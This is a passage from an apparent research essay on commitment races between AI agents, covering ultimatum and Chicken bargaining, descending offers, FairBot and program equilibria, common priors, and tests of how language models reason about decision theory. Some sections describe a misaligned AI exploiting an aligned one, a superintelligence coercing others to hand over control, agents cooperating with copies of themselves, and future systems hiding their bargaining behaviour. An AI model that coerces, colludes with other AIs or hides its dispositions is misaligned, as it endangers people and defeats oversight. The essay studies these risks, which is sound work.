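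People seem to reject low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. In one set of experiments reported in *Ultimatum Game*, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers, so proposers would earn an average of $4.74 by offering $4 and $3.15 by offering $3. The page suggests that rejecting offers this often may make sense where doves are common.

### Proportional rejection in Chicken

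Samin extends the rule to other games. The agent works out what the other side would get from a fair outcome, then gives in to threats just rarely enough that the other side would get less on average by threatening. In Samin's example of Chicken, which uses different payoffs from those here, the agent swerves 97% of the time against a driver who has committed to going straight.

With the payoffs used here, suppose the fair outcome gives each driver −0.5. To make a commitment to dare worth less than that, the other driver must dare in return with a probability just over 5%. That driver then gets about 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45, which is 0.45 worse than swerving. It gains nothing from this extra loss if its opponent was never going to change its mind.

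Whether the policy is worth adopting depends on how many opponents respond to it. Suppose a share s of them read the driver's policy and choose the best reply, and the rest dare no matter what the driver does.

| Driver's policy | Against a responsive opponent | Against a fixed opponent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve if the other dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Proportional rejection | −0.5 | −1.45 | −1.45 + 0.95s |
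| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10 + 10s |

Proportional rejection is the best of these policies if s is between about 47% and 94.5%. Below that range the driver should give way, and above it the driver should always dare. Proportional rejection is therefore sensible for a wide range of priors and much safer than always daring, but a driver that is sure enough that others will respond to it still has reason to dare.

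In a related objection, DiGiovanni argues that a fair policy can reliably prevent conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or the other side chooses its own policy in response to it. He doubts that either condition holds, because each side has the same reason not to let its policy depend on the other's demands. A reader of Samin's post made the same point about threateners and their targets.

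The rule also requires knowing the other side's payoffs. If the other driver loses only 2 in a crash instead of 10, a 5% risk of crashing is an expected loss of only 0.1, so daring is still worth more to it than the fair outcome. To deter it, the first driver would have to dare at least 25% of the time. Samin advises an agent not to give in if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. In Chicken, that means crashing into every driver that has committed to dare.

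Finally, an agent has to know whether it is facing a threat. It should swerve to avoid a boulder, and a farmer should not refuse a harvest because the yield is "unfair". A robot that someone built to demand $9 is different, because giving in to it encourages people to build more such robots. A reader objected that agents then have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that an agent should not swerve for a boulder if someone put it there because they expected others to swerve. This seems right, but to apply it an agent needs a view about why its opponent is stubborn, and two agents may disagree about that as well.

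### Descending offers

Yudkowsky proposed a different way of dealing with disagreements about fairness in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate throughout, they get 12 each, and if both defect throughout, they get 8 each. One agent offers to cooperate in only three of the rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the other agent 9 and itself 14. The other agent would do better by accepting than it would if both defected throughout. Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because otherwise everyone who can read its code will offer it this bargain and nothing better.

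An agent with its own standard of fairness can still accept some unfair bargains. If it considers 12 for each side fair, it could agree to 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side also gets less than 12 and so gains nothing by insisting on a different standard.

Yudkowsky turned this into a procedure. Each agent lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair, and each later outcome is less fair to that agent and worse for the other. His example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the agent's own payoff first. The agents settle where their lists meet.

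Suppose A has this list, and B believes that the fair outcome is 98 for A and 102 for B. B's list might be (98, 102), (97, 100), (96, 98), where each pair gives A's payoff first. The lists meet at (96, 98). B would have received 100 by accepting A's standard, and A would have received 98 by accepting B's, so each loses 2 by insisting on its own standard, but they avoid a fight. If A had started from a greedier standard, (102, 98), and reduced its offers at the same rate, they would have met at (94, 94), which is worse for both.

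Armstrong proposed an alternative in the comments, in which each agent receives what the other considers its fair share. In this example they would get (98, 100), which is better for both than (96, 98). But B's payoff would no longer depend on B's own standard, so B could declare that A deserves only 90 and still get 100. Even a slightly spiteful agent would do so, whereas under Yudkowsky's procedure this would reduce its own payoff. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not regard itself as exploited.

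If both sides adopt descending offers, they can avoid conflict unless their standards are very far apart. DiGiovanni objects that one side may refuse to join. He imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, bargaining with an aligned one, Friendly. Clippy refuses because it is confident that Friendly will back down if there is no such procedure, and it does not mind a fight very much. It also expects Friendly to make a harder demand once both have joined, because Friendly will then know that a disagreement can't lead to a damaging fight.

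Suppose that joining gives each side a payoff of at best −0.5 in Chicken. Clippy then does better by staying out and daring only if the probability that Friendly swerves is above 95%. DiGiovanni himself suspects that Clippy should not be so confident. But the required confidence falls if Clippy also expects joining to bring a harder demand from Friendly. For example, it falls to 92% if the expected payoff from joining is −0.8.

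Friendly could promise to ask for no more if Clippy joins than it would have if Clippy hadn't. To believe this promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

### Cooperation between programs

Yudkowsky's third claim is that we should doubt stories in which whoever commits first takes $9 and leaves the other with $1, especially if the agent with less computing power comes out ahead. He says that the same kind of doubt led him to develop his decision theory. He doubted that two perfectly rational beings who understood each other would have no choice but to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so he looked for a way out.

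The Prisoner's Dilemma has such a way out. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then makes a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One of his examples, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs given earlier, two CliqueBots earn their players $1,000,000 each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most $1,000.

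CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against a program that differs from it by a single space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) replaces the comparison of code with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only when the other program does.

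It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which looks like an endless regress. The solution uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theorem says that it can also prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that it has a proof.
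2. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate. So if the statement is provable, it is true.
3. The proof system can itself carry out this reasoning about the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

Real programs can't search forever, so Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies a FairBot that looks only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough and defect if it is too low for them to complete any proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since put results of this kind into computer-checkable form in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

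FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that checks how its opponent would treat a program that always defects. This lets it cooperate with FairBot but defect against unconditional cooperators.

DiGiovanni notes that none of this requires an updateless agent. An agent that follows causal decision theory would also submit a FairBot if it had the chance, because its choice of program affects what the other program does. The cooperation comes from readable code and binding commitments, which both agents already have in his model of bargaining.

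### Why the same method does not settle Chicken

A version of FairBot for Chicken swerves if it can prove that the other program swerves, and otherwise dares. By the same argument, two copies with a high enough limit both swerve and get −0.5 each. Neither player can improve on this, because any program that dares against FairBot will crash. So the even outcome is a program equilibrium.

But it is not the only equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which the players don't randomise is still an equilibrium when they submit programs. Suppose A's program always dares and B's always swerves. A gets 0, the highest payoff in the game. B gets −1 and cannot do better, because every alternative program either also swerves or crashes. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both outcomes the drivers were fighting over remain equilibria.

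There are many more program equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a theorem by Tennenholtz that program equilibria can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff its opponent can force on it. In Chicken that lowest payoff is −1, since a driver can always swerve if its opponent dares. If the programs can use a shared lottery, they can give A −0.1 and B −0.9, or the reverse, or anything in between.

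Readable programs add a good equilibrium to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which otherwise has only a bad one. Chicken already has two efficient equilibria; readable programs add more, and the players still disagree about which to choose. If A submits a program that always dares and B submits the Chicken version of FairBot, they crash because the two programs belong to different equilibria. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) observes that most work on such programs studies the equilibria but not the failure to coordinate on one.

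The Prisoner's Dilemma can raise this problem too once the players have more options. In Yudkowsky's four-round version, the outcomes (12, 12) and (9, 14) are both better for each player than mutual defection, but the players will disagree about which to choose.

So capable agents' ability to escape the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence that they can solve bargaining problems. Soto adds that although we should usually expect a superintelligence to manage tasks that look impossible to us, some tasks become harder as the agents improve. Improving a Go program helps it beat humans but not copies of itself. More intelligent agents find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Soto accepts that better coordination could outweigh this, but says that claim needs its own argument.

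The behavior of programs that can read each other is also hard to predict. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch and colleagues (2022) found pairs of such programs that cooperate where one would expect them to defect, and pairs that defect where one would expect them to cooperate. They concluded that researchers still have a poor understanding of even single games between such programs.

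### Is there a general solution?

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less confident than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory. He told Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seemed to have got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He also thought agents might just try to win the races as cleverly as they could, or end up with a messy mixture of racing and trading.

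Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve. He said he had described properties that a solution should have, which was enough to rule out some naive proposals, but did not claim he could derive the solution from first principles. *Ultimatum Game* likewise states that nobody has derived a formal solution for two agents of this kind. Proportional rejection is therefore a proposal about how ideal agents might behave, but its supporters have yet to show that any decision theory recommends it.

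Kokotajlo thinks that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he is not sure that the AI systems people build will be like that. Developers might use a standard decision theory under which an agent gives the best reply to whatever it faces, or a young system might pick up such habits from its surroundings. Either way, the system could get caught in a commitment race before it was wise enough to change itself.

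He also suspects that no simple algorithm in the family of causal, evidential and updateless decision theory would do well among many different agents that learn about each other and make commitments over a long time. Many humans might outperform the best such algorithm. People have defences against exploitation that they did not derive from a theory, such as a sense of fairness, and they can learn from history which norms have worked between groups with different ideas of fairness.

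An AI system might have something similar. Kokotajlo imagines an agent that maximises expected utility but avoids any action that a built-in classifier judges would amount to being exploited. A clever opponent might look for forms of exploitation that the classifier misses, so the agent should be able to improve the classifier through moral and philosophical reasoning, while also using it to check that reasoning. If many agents have such defences, making threats becomes a poor strategy, because a bully will often end up in a damaging fight and others may join forces against it.

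One reader doubted that this defence would work reliably. Potential exploiters could, for the same reason, adopt equally rigid rules against compromising, and the two sides would then fight. Kokotajlo agreed in part, saying that an agent that never gives in to threats cannot be exploited by them but can still be badly hurt by an opponent that committed itself earlier.

Dai questioned whether human behaviour was a good model, since people often give in to threats and governments negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learn from humans or defer to them might be no better, and they could face threats unlike any in human history. Kokotajlo replied that human society still mostly functions. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai answered that exploitation could become much worse. Human exploiters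 have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and hand over control. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to cooperate at least as well as people do, but he considers the remaining risk high enough to make the problem one of his main priorities.

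## Whether capable agents come to share priors and decision procedures

Two drivers with a common prior expect to crash at most once in 37 games of Chicken, whereas drivers with different priors may crash every time. The risk of conflict between capable AI systems therefore depends a good deal on whether they would have similar priors, or would at least reason so similarly that when one holds back, the other tends to as well. Economists have argued about the first question since the 1960s, though they were discussing people.

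### The common prior assumption

In 1967 and 1968 John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games whose players do not know each other's goals or information. He modelled the players as if a lottery with known odds had given each of them some private information. If two such players assign different probabilities to an event, they must have learned different things. Economists call this the common prior assumption. Its defenders share Aumann's view that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

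Aumann drew a surprising consequence in 1976. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. The proof is short:

1. A's evidence sorts the possible states of the world into groups, and A knows only which group contains the actual state. B's evidence sorts them into different groups.
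2. Suppose it is common knowledge that A gives the event a probability of 0.7. Then there is a set of states, M, that contains the actual one and consists of whole groups of A's and also of whole groups of B's. A's probability is 0.7 throughout M.
3. Since this holds in every one of A's groups within M, the prior gives the event a probability of 0.7 within M as a whole.
4. If B's probability were commonly known to be 0.6, the same reasoning would show that the prior gives the event 0.6 within M.
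5. A single prior cannot do both, so A and B must have the same probability.

With two priors, steps 3 and 4 concern different distributions, so there is no contradiction. Even with one prior, the theorem is of limited help to the drivers. It applies only once their forecasts are common knowledge, and a driver in a commitment race has a reason to avoid learning the other's forecast. It also concerns what people believe after learning each other's opinions, and two updateless drivers could reach the same belief this way and still follow the policies they had already chosen.

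Stephen Morris surveyed the arguments for assuming a common prior in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) and did not find them conclusive. One is that rationality requires a common prior, but the standard theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another. It lets people start from different priors just as it lets them have different tastes. Another is that people with enough shared experience will come to agree, which is true only under certain conditions. A third is that economists could explain almost anything if they could assign people any priors. This may be a good reason to keep the assumption in economic models, but it doesn't show that real agents are likely to share a prior.

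One could defend the first argument by specifying a prior that every rational agent ought to have. Ray Solomonoff's proposal, also from the 1960s, gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can generate. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If a hypothesis takes three more bits in one language than in another, its odds are eight times lower in the first. An agent using the first language might give a probability of 2% to the "crazy" driver that always dares, while an agent using the second would give about 14%. The updateless Alice described earlier should dare below 10% and swerve above it, so she would dare with the first language and swerve with the second. Enough data makes the choice of language irrelevant to an updateful agent, but not to an updateless one.

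In many economic models, the prior is a convenient fiction, because the people being modeled always knew something. An updateless agent, however, uses its prior every time it chooses. Even after enough shared experience for an economist to ignore differences in priors, those differences might therefore determine whether two updateless agents fight.

### What agents can learn about each other

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main result on shared experience in 1962. Suppose two observers watch the same endless stream of data, and each gives positive probability to everything the other considers possible. Then both can be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will become arbitrarily close.

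Suppose two observers want to know how often a certain driver swerves. One starts with an estimate of 97% and gives it as much weight as 100 observed games. The other starts at 50% and gives that as much weight as two games. After both watch 1,000 games in which the driver swerves 900 times, their estimates are 90.6% and 89.9%. The gap between them has shrunk from 47 percentage points to less than one.

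However, the theorem puts no bound on how long agreement takes. Suppose one observer thinks the driver will behave as usual when the stakes become enormous, and the other thinks it will start to dare. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities for what happens in low-stakes games, so watching a million of them would not bring the observers any closer to agreement. They would agree after seeing enough high-stakes games, but the first crash might happen before then.

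Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) extended this kind of result to players who learn about each other. Their players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees all past moves and plays a best reply to its beliefs about the other's strategy. If these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some positive probability to the strategy its opponent is actually using, the players learn to predict each other's moves. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which each strategy is a best reply to the other.

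It can be hard to ensure that agents' priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability to what the other agents actually do. Suppose two drivers play Chicken repeatedly, and each cares only about the next game. Each assumes that the other swerves at some fixed but unknown rate, and starts with a firm estimate of 97%. Daring is the better choice only if that rate is above 94.7%. Both drivers dare and crash three times, which lowers their estimates to 94.2%, so they start to swerve. After twelve games of mutual swerving, their estimates are back above the threshold, and they dare and crash again. In the long run they crash in one game out of 19, which is 19 times as often as drivers who randomise independently in equilibrium. Each ends up with an accurate estimate of how often the other swerves, but neither considers that the other might be choosing in exactly the same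 way.

DiGiovanni considers Kalai and Lehrer's result as an objection to his view and replies that the agents' data would not settle what they should believe about their current bargain. Alice can use Bob's past decisions to forecast his program. But Bob based those decisions on his beliefs about other agents, which have probably changed since, and he may have made them when the stakes were lower or the environment was more orderly, so it is unclear how she should extrapolate. This shows that another reasonable agent could make a different forecast, not that Alice's would be bad.

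These theorems are also about beliefs after learning, whereas updateless agents act on the priors they started with. That is why the two updateless agents answered Omega differently even though they already agreed on every relevant fact.

This does not matter in cases like the urn example, where updateless and updateful choice agree. Two updateless agents who watch the weather for long enough will respond to what they observe in much the same way. But in bargaining, an agent may choose to ignore what it learns about the other side, so the theorems are least useful for beliefs about an opponent's policy, which matter most here.

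Updateless decision procedures would help more if the agents learned first and became updateless later, because what each then treated as its prior would already reflect a long period of shared experience. But an agent in a commitment race has a reason to bind itself early, before its beliefs have had time to converge with those of other agents.

### If one choice settles the other

Two agents that reason alike might avoid conflict without learning anything about each other. A driver facing an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice. Swerving then yields −0.5 and daring yields −10, so the driver swerves. This argument assumes evidential or functional decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the driver would hold its estimate of the copy's move fixed, because its own choice does not cause the copy's.

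Swerving can be the right choice even if the drivers aren't certain that they are alike. An opponent is a mirror if its choice is sure to match the driver's own. The table shows how likely it must be that the opponent is a mirror before the driver should swerve.

| What the driver expects from opponents that are not mirrors | It should swerve if the chance of a mirror is above |
|---|---|
| All of them swerve whatever it does | 5% |
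| 97% swerve whatever it does, and the rest dare | about 2.2% |
| All of them learn its policy and give the best reply | about 9.5% |

These figures are low because a crash is far worse than any other outcome. A driver that sees a one-in-ten chance of meeting a mirror should hold back, even if it is sure that every other kind of opponent will yield. This seems to me the strongest argument for expecting peace between capable agents, and it does not require all of them to be alike.

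DiGiovanni replies that agents may share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, which he defines as the whole process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice of program. Two agents could both regard functional decision theory as the ideal and still model the bargain differently, attend to different evidence about other agents, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. They might also have different evidence when they commit. If so, one agent's decision to make a fair demand does not determine what the other will do.

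DiGiovanni also quotes David Pearce's 1984 objection to a standard defence of Nash equilibrium. In that defence, a player can work out the other's choice by imagining itself in the other's position. Pearce answered that this works only if there is a single rational choice, and that game theorists had assumed there was one without deriving it from rationality. DiGiovanni expects rational agents to form several clusters, with agents able to predict each other from similarity alone only if they are in the same cluster.

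If a driver cannot tell which cluster its opponent belongs to, the table suggests even fairly small clusters would do a lot to prevent crashes. The protection disappears once the driver knows its opponent comes from a different cluster, and agents who can read each other's code may well know this. The protection also depends on what counts as the same choice. The two systems that went to war over the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards both decided to demand what was fair and to punish anyone who asked for more. Described that way, they made the same choice, but their demands were incompatible.

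### Which agents would survive

Competition or training might make agents alike even if reasoning does not. But selection preserves a mixture when some agents are updateless and always dare, and the rest are updateful and swerve against them. Daring does well against opponents that yield, but, as with the drivers who met at random, it is advantageous only while fewer than one in 19 agents do it.

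Agents that divide a resource may or may not converge on the same demand. Suppose they can ask for a third, a half or two thirds, and get nothing if their demands exceed the whole. If everyone asks for half, a newcomer who asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less gets less, so the fair demand is stable. But a population split equally between agents that ask for a third and agents that ask for two thirds is also stable. Everyone in it averages a third, while a newcomer who asks for half averages only a quarter, because half its bargains fail. This population has no tendency to move towards the fair demand, even though a quarter of its meetings end without a deal. Agents with different histories could therefore bring different bargaining habits to a negotiation, even if each habit had worked well for the agent that held it.

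Soto gives a reason to doubt that updateless agents would last. He compares them to bettors who maximise their expected wealth, and updateful agents to bettors who stake only a fraction of their wealth. If a bet at even odds wins 60% of the time, a bettor who stakes everything each round has the highest expected wealth, but only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. A bettor who follows the Kelly rule stakes 20% each round, and their wealth grows by about 2% a round in the long run. An updateless agent that always dares gambles on its prior in a similar way, gaining a lot if others yield and facing ruin if they do not.

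On the other hand, Soto also notes that updateful agents might lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them. He does not claim to know which effect would be stronger, and the answer may differ between training, competition on Earth and encounters between distant civilisations. The comparison with betting works best when an agent bets many times and a bad loss stops it from betting again. Agents that meet for a single decisive bargain have not yet faced the selection that would remove reckless ones.

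Selection also acts on what agents do rather than on the decision theory they follow. An agent that follows causal decision theory can commit to daring if it expects to gain from it, and its opponents will then treat it much like an updateless agent. Selection for success in bargaining would therefore not push agents towards a single decision theory, still less towards a single prior.

### What language models say about decision theory

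Language models are the most capable AI agents that researchers can now question directly. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice gives evidence about what a predictor or a similar agent does. The best known is the two-box problem described earlier, with box B closed. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the study found that models more inclined to take only box B also tended to reason better about decision theory and score higher on general ability tests.

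The dataset is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing would score 40%, and 130 questions about attitudes, which have no correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. The best models thus understand these problems about as well as the test can measure.

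Their attitudes seem to be converging as well. In tests from June 2025, every model chose one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the exercise with the models of early 2026 and added the Smoking Lesion, a puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself does no harm. Causal decision theory recommends smoking and taking both boxes. A simple form of evidential decision theory recommends abstaining and taking one box. The pattern in the title, one box and smoking, fits functional decision theory better than either. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate puzzle about probability.)

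*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports a more direct test, in which models had to say which decision theory is correct. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading models from rival companies, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. They may agree because the theory is right or because both learned from the same online discussions, and either explanation would make their agreement less of a coincidence.

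Such answers are limited evidence of how a model would act. Cooper examined 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential decision theory. Updateful and updateless versions of that theory give different recommendations on only two of them, so the model's disagreements reveal little about whether it would act updatelessly. On another of the 17, a disguised version of the Smoking Lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks both evidential and functional decision theory favour smoking there. A model may therefore give a theory's answer to a famous puzzle without applying the theory to an unfamiliar one.

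Some questions also fail to measure what the model would do. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reproduces one in which an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more in line with causal than with evidential decision theory. The model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but a supporter of evidential decision theory could give it too.

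None of these questions measures a model's prior. Cooper and colleagues come closer with a separate benchmark that checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent. For example, one instance of a model is asked how likely A is, and another is asked how likely A and B are together, which should never be the higher figure. Even the best models remain well below the benchmark's estimated ceiling. Copies of one model therefore do not yet answer as if from one coherent prior, even though they have the same weights.

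### Training models against their own copies

The experiment with Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 shows how training can change these attitudes. The model played Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 point and the other gained 2.

For each prompt, the experimenters collected 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. The cooperators average −0.07 and the defectors 1.07, so training favours defection, even though 16 cooperators would have earned 1 point each and 16 defectors would have earned nothing.

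Before training, Kimi often reasoned that an identical copy would do whatever it did, and cooperated. After 70 training steps it defected, and it was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and two moved the other way. Training taught the models not to rely on their shared decision procedure, even though they shared it about as completely as two agents can.

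The effect may be much weaker in ordinary training. The experimenters designed the set-up to produce it with few resources, and note that developers could probably train against it. The training signal depended on the difference from the group's average, so a group that cooperated unanimously gained nothing from doing so. One reader who favours functional decision theory thought even that theory should recommend defecting in these conditions.

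The change in Kimi's answers also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, none of its answers agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational; afterwards, 18 of 20 did. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on updateless choice appeared, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, all 20 answers were no, both before and after training.

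### How models treat each other in games

How models act when another agent is involved matters more than the theories they state. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that a model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched its own as with a copy of itself. Cooperation depended on inferred correlation rather than shared identity, as the argument from mirrors requires.

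The same study found large differences between model families, including in how readily they forgave or exploited others. Some families even responded in opposite ways to an identical instruction to be rational. This is close to DiGiovanni's point that agents can accept the same ideal and draw different conclusions from it. Za and colleagues used 5 to 10 trial scenarios to predict a model's behaviour, and their predictions explained about half of the variation on average and 70% at best. That is useful for assessing a model before release, but a driver in Chicken would need to be far more certain of its opponent before deciding not to swerve.

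Similar behaviour can also have different causes. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. If it cooperates because it cares about the group, it should continue even when the copy's rewards conflict with its own, but if it cooperates only because the two share goals, it should stop when their interests diverge. In the 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, some OpenAI agents seemed to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. Since the agents may have seen their interests as aligned, we can infer little from this about how they would divide something each wanted for itself.

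To separate such motives, Perrault and Wilder placed models in a simulated economy. In one scenario, a model has 9 credits and must pay 10 at the end of the round, or the environment shuts it down. Another model has 20 credits. The first model chooses among packages of tasks that pay the two of them different amounts. The experimenters can vary the payoffs, what the other model will learn and how similar it is to test whether help depends on expected returns. They found that different models acted for substantively different reasons. They also warn that current models' dispositions are not very stable, and that changing the framing or suggested role can alter their behaviour dramatically.

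*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studied language models that play games by submitting programs, each of which receives the other side's code as an input. The experiments tested whether the models could predict what such programs would do, and which strategies the models settled on in pairs and in evolving populations. The models reached approximate program equilibria, so conditional commitments between AI agents are no longer purely theoretical. But Chicken has many such equilibria, and knowing that models can reach one does not tell us which one two rivals would choose.

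In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested ordinary moves instead of programs. The models they tested, now several generations old, did particularly well in games in the Prisoner's Dilemma family but poorly in games that require coordination, such as the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to meet but each prefers a different place. Like Chicken, this game has two efficient outcomes, and the players disagree about which is better. Newer models may well do better at coordination, but strength in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not be enough to show that.

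To learn whether two models would clash in Chicken, researchers would need to measure how likely each thinks the other is to swerve, and whether it acts on that estimate. Two models that both endorse functional decision theory could give estimates of 90% and 96%, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold for driving straight, so only one would swerve. They could also give 96% and 97%, which are both above the threshold, so they would crash. Researchers would also need to vary the stakes and check whether the models stick to their policies after seeing the other side's move. Even then, the results would come from games in which models that crash lose only points. The systems that might later bargain over something important will have been trained differently from the models tested, and they may have reason to hide how they would behave.

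## Revising the prior and choosing what to ignore

Two updateless agents with different priors can end up in conflict because each follows the policy that looked best under its own prior. Several researchers have tried to reduce this danger by modifying updatelessness. In some proposals, the agent rebuilds its prior when it discovers that it had overlooked something. In others, it stays updateless about some kinds of information and learns from the rest. All of these proposals face a trade-off that Soto described in the essay Yudkowsky replied to.

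### What an agent gives up by learning

Soto's example is counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi in place of the coin. Omega asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $1000, provided the agent would have handed over the $100 had it been odd. An agent that has never calculated the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so a policy of paying is worth $450, just as it was with the coin. But an agent that calculates the digit, finds it is odd and acts on this will refuse to pay.

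An agent that expects to meet Omega therefore has a reason not to let the digit affect what it does. Soto describes the benefit as coordination between counterfactual selves. The agent in the odd case pays to benefit the agent in the even case, but only while it gives weight to both cases.

Knowing the digit could also be useful, for example if a quiz host asks for it. If that were its only use, the agent could calculate the digit on the show and then forget it. If ignorance helped only with Omega's bet, the agent could resolve to accept that bet and otherwise learn freely. Usually the agent can't foresee when knowing the digit will help or when it will hurt, and it faces the same choice about every other fact it might learn.

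If an agent learns everything and then decides which information to use, Soto argues, that decision must itself either depend on the information or not. Suppose Bob reads Alice's program and finds that it dares. If he uses this fact because it would save him from a crash, Alice could have foreseen this and made her program dare for that reason. If he would have ignored the program whatever it contained, he gains nothing by reading it. He could also use what he reads in some cases and ignore it in others, but he would have to choose the rule for this in advance, using only his prior.

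Uncertainty about the digit of pi is logical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory handles badly because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. The best-known alternative is logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a logical inductor sets a price each day for every arithmetical statement, as if the statement were a stock, while a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. The price of "the trillionth digit of pi is odd" might stay near 0.5 for a long time before it moves to 0 or 1.

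Soto and Abram Demski built a model of updateless choice on logical inductors, partly in the hope of reconciling learning with coordination. The model leaves open what the agent should update on, because an updateless agent has to take its probabilities from the inductor's prices on some particular day. If it picks an early day, it accepts Omega's bet but relies on crude guesses about everything else, whereas a late day gives it accurate probabilities but leads it to refuse the bet.

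Soto concludes that the trade-off comes from combining learning with game theory and that no theory will remove it for every prior. But he allows that advanced agents might find reliable patterns in what kinds of information are safe, which could make the problem small in practice.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues address a narrower problem. An agent may be unaware of a possibility, which is different from thinking it unlikely. Someone who has never heard of a rule in a board game hasn't assigned it any probability, even a low one. An agent that commits early has had little time to think of everything relevant, so it might, for instance, never have considered that its counterpart could have a different standard of fairness. This happened to the two systems that went to war over the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

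In the example, Alice at first conceives only of the normal predictor, so always daring looks perfect to her. Then she sees the predictor dare and thinks of the "crazy" type for the first time.

She cannot use her old prior to decide how to respond to a type it does not include. If she simply updated on what she saw, she would swerve, and any normal predictor could get her to swerve by daring.

Macé and colleagues propose something in between. Alice works out what prior she should have started with if she had already thought of the crazy type, then follows the best policy under that prior. She uses the daring as a reminder that such drivers exist, but not as evidence that she has met one. She should swerve if her rebuilt prior gives the crazy type a probability c above 1/10, the same threshold as before, and otherwise stick to her original policy.

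They compare three kinds of updateless agent:

- A *closed-minded* agent ignores what it has newly thought of and keeps to its plan. This is not always possible, because the discovery may be that an action in the plan cannot be carried out.
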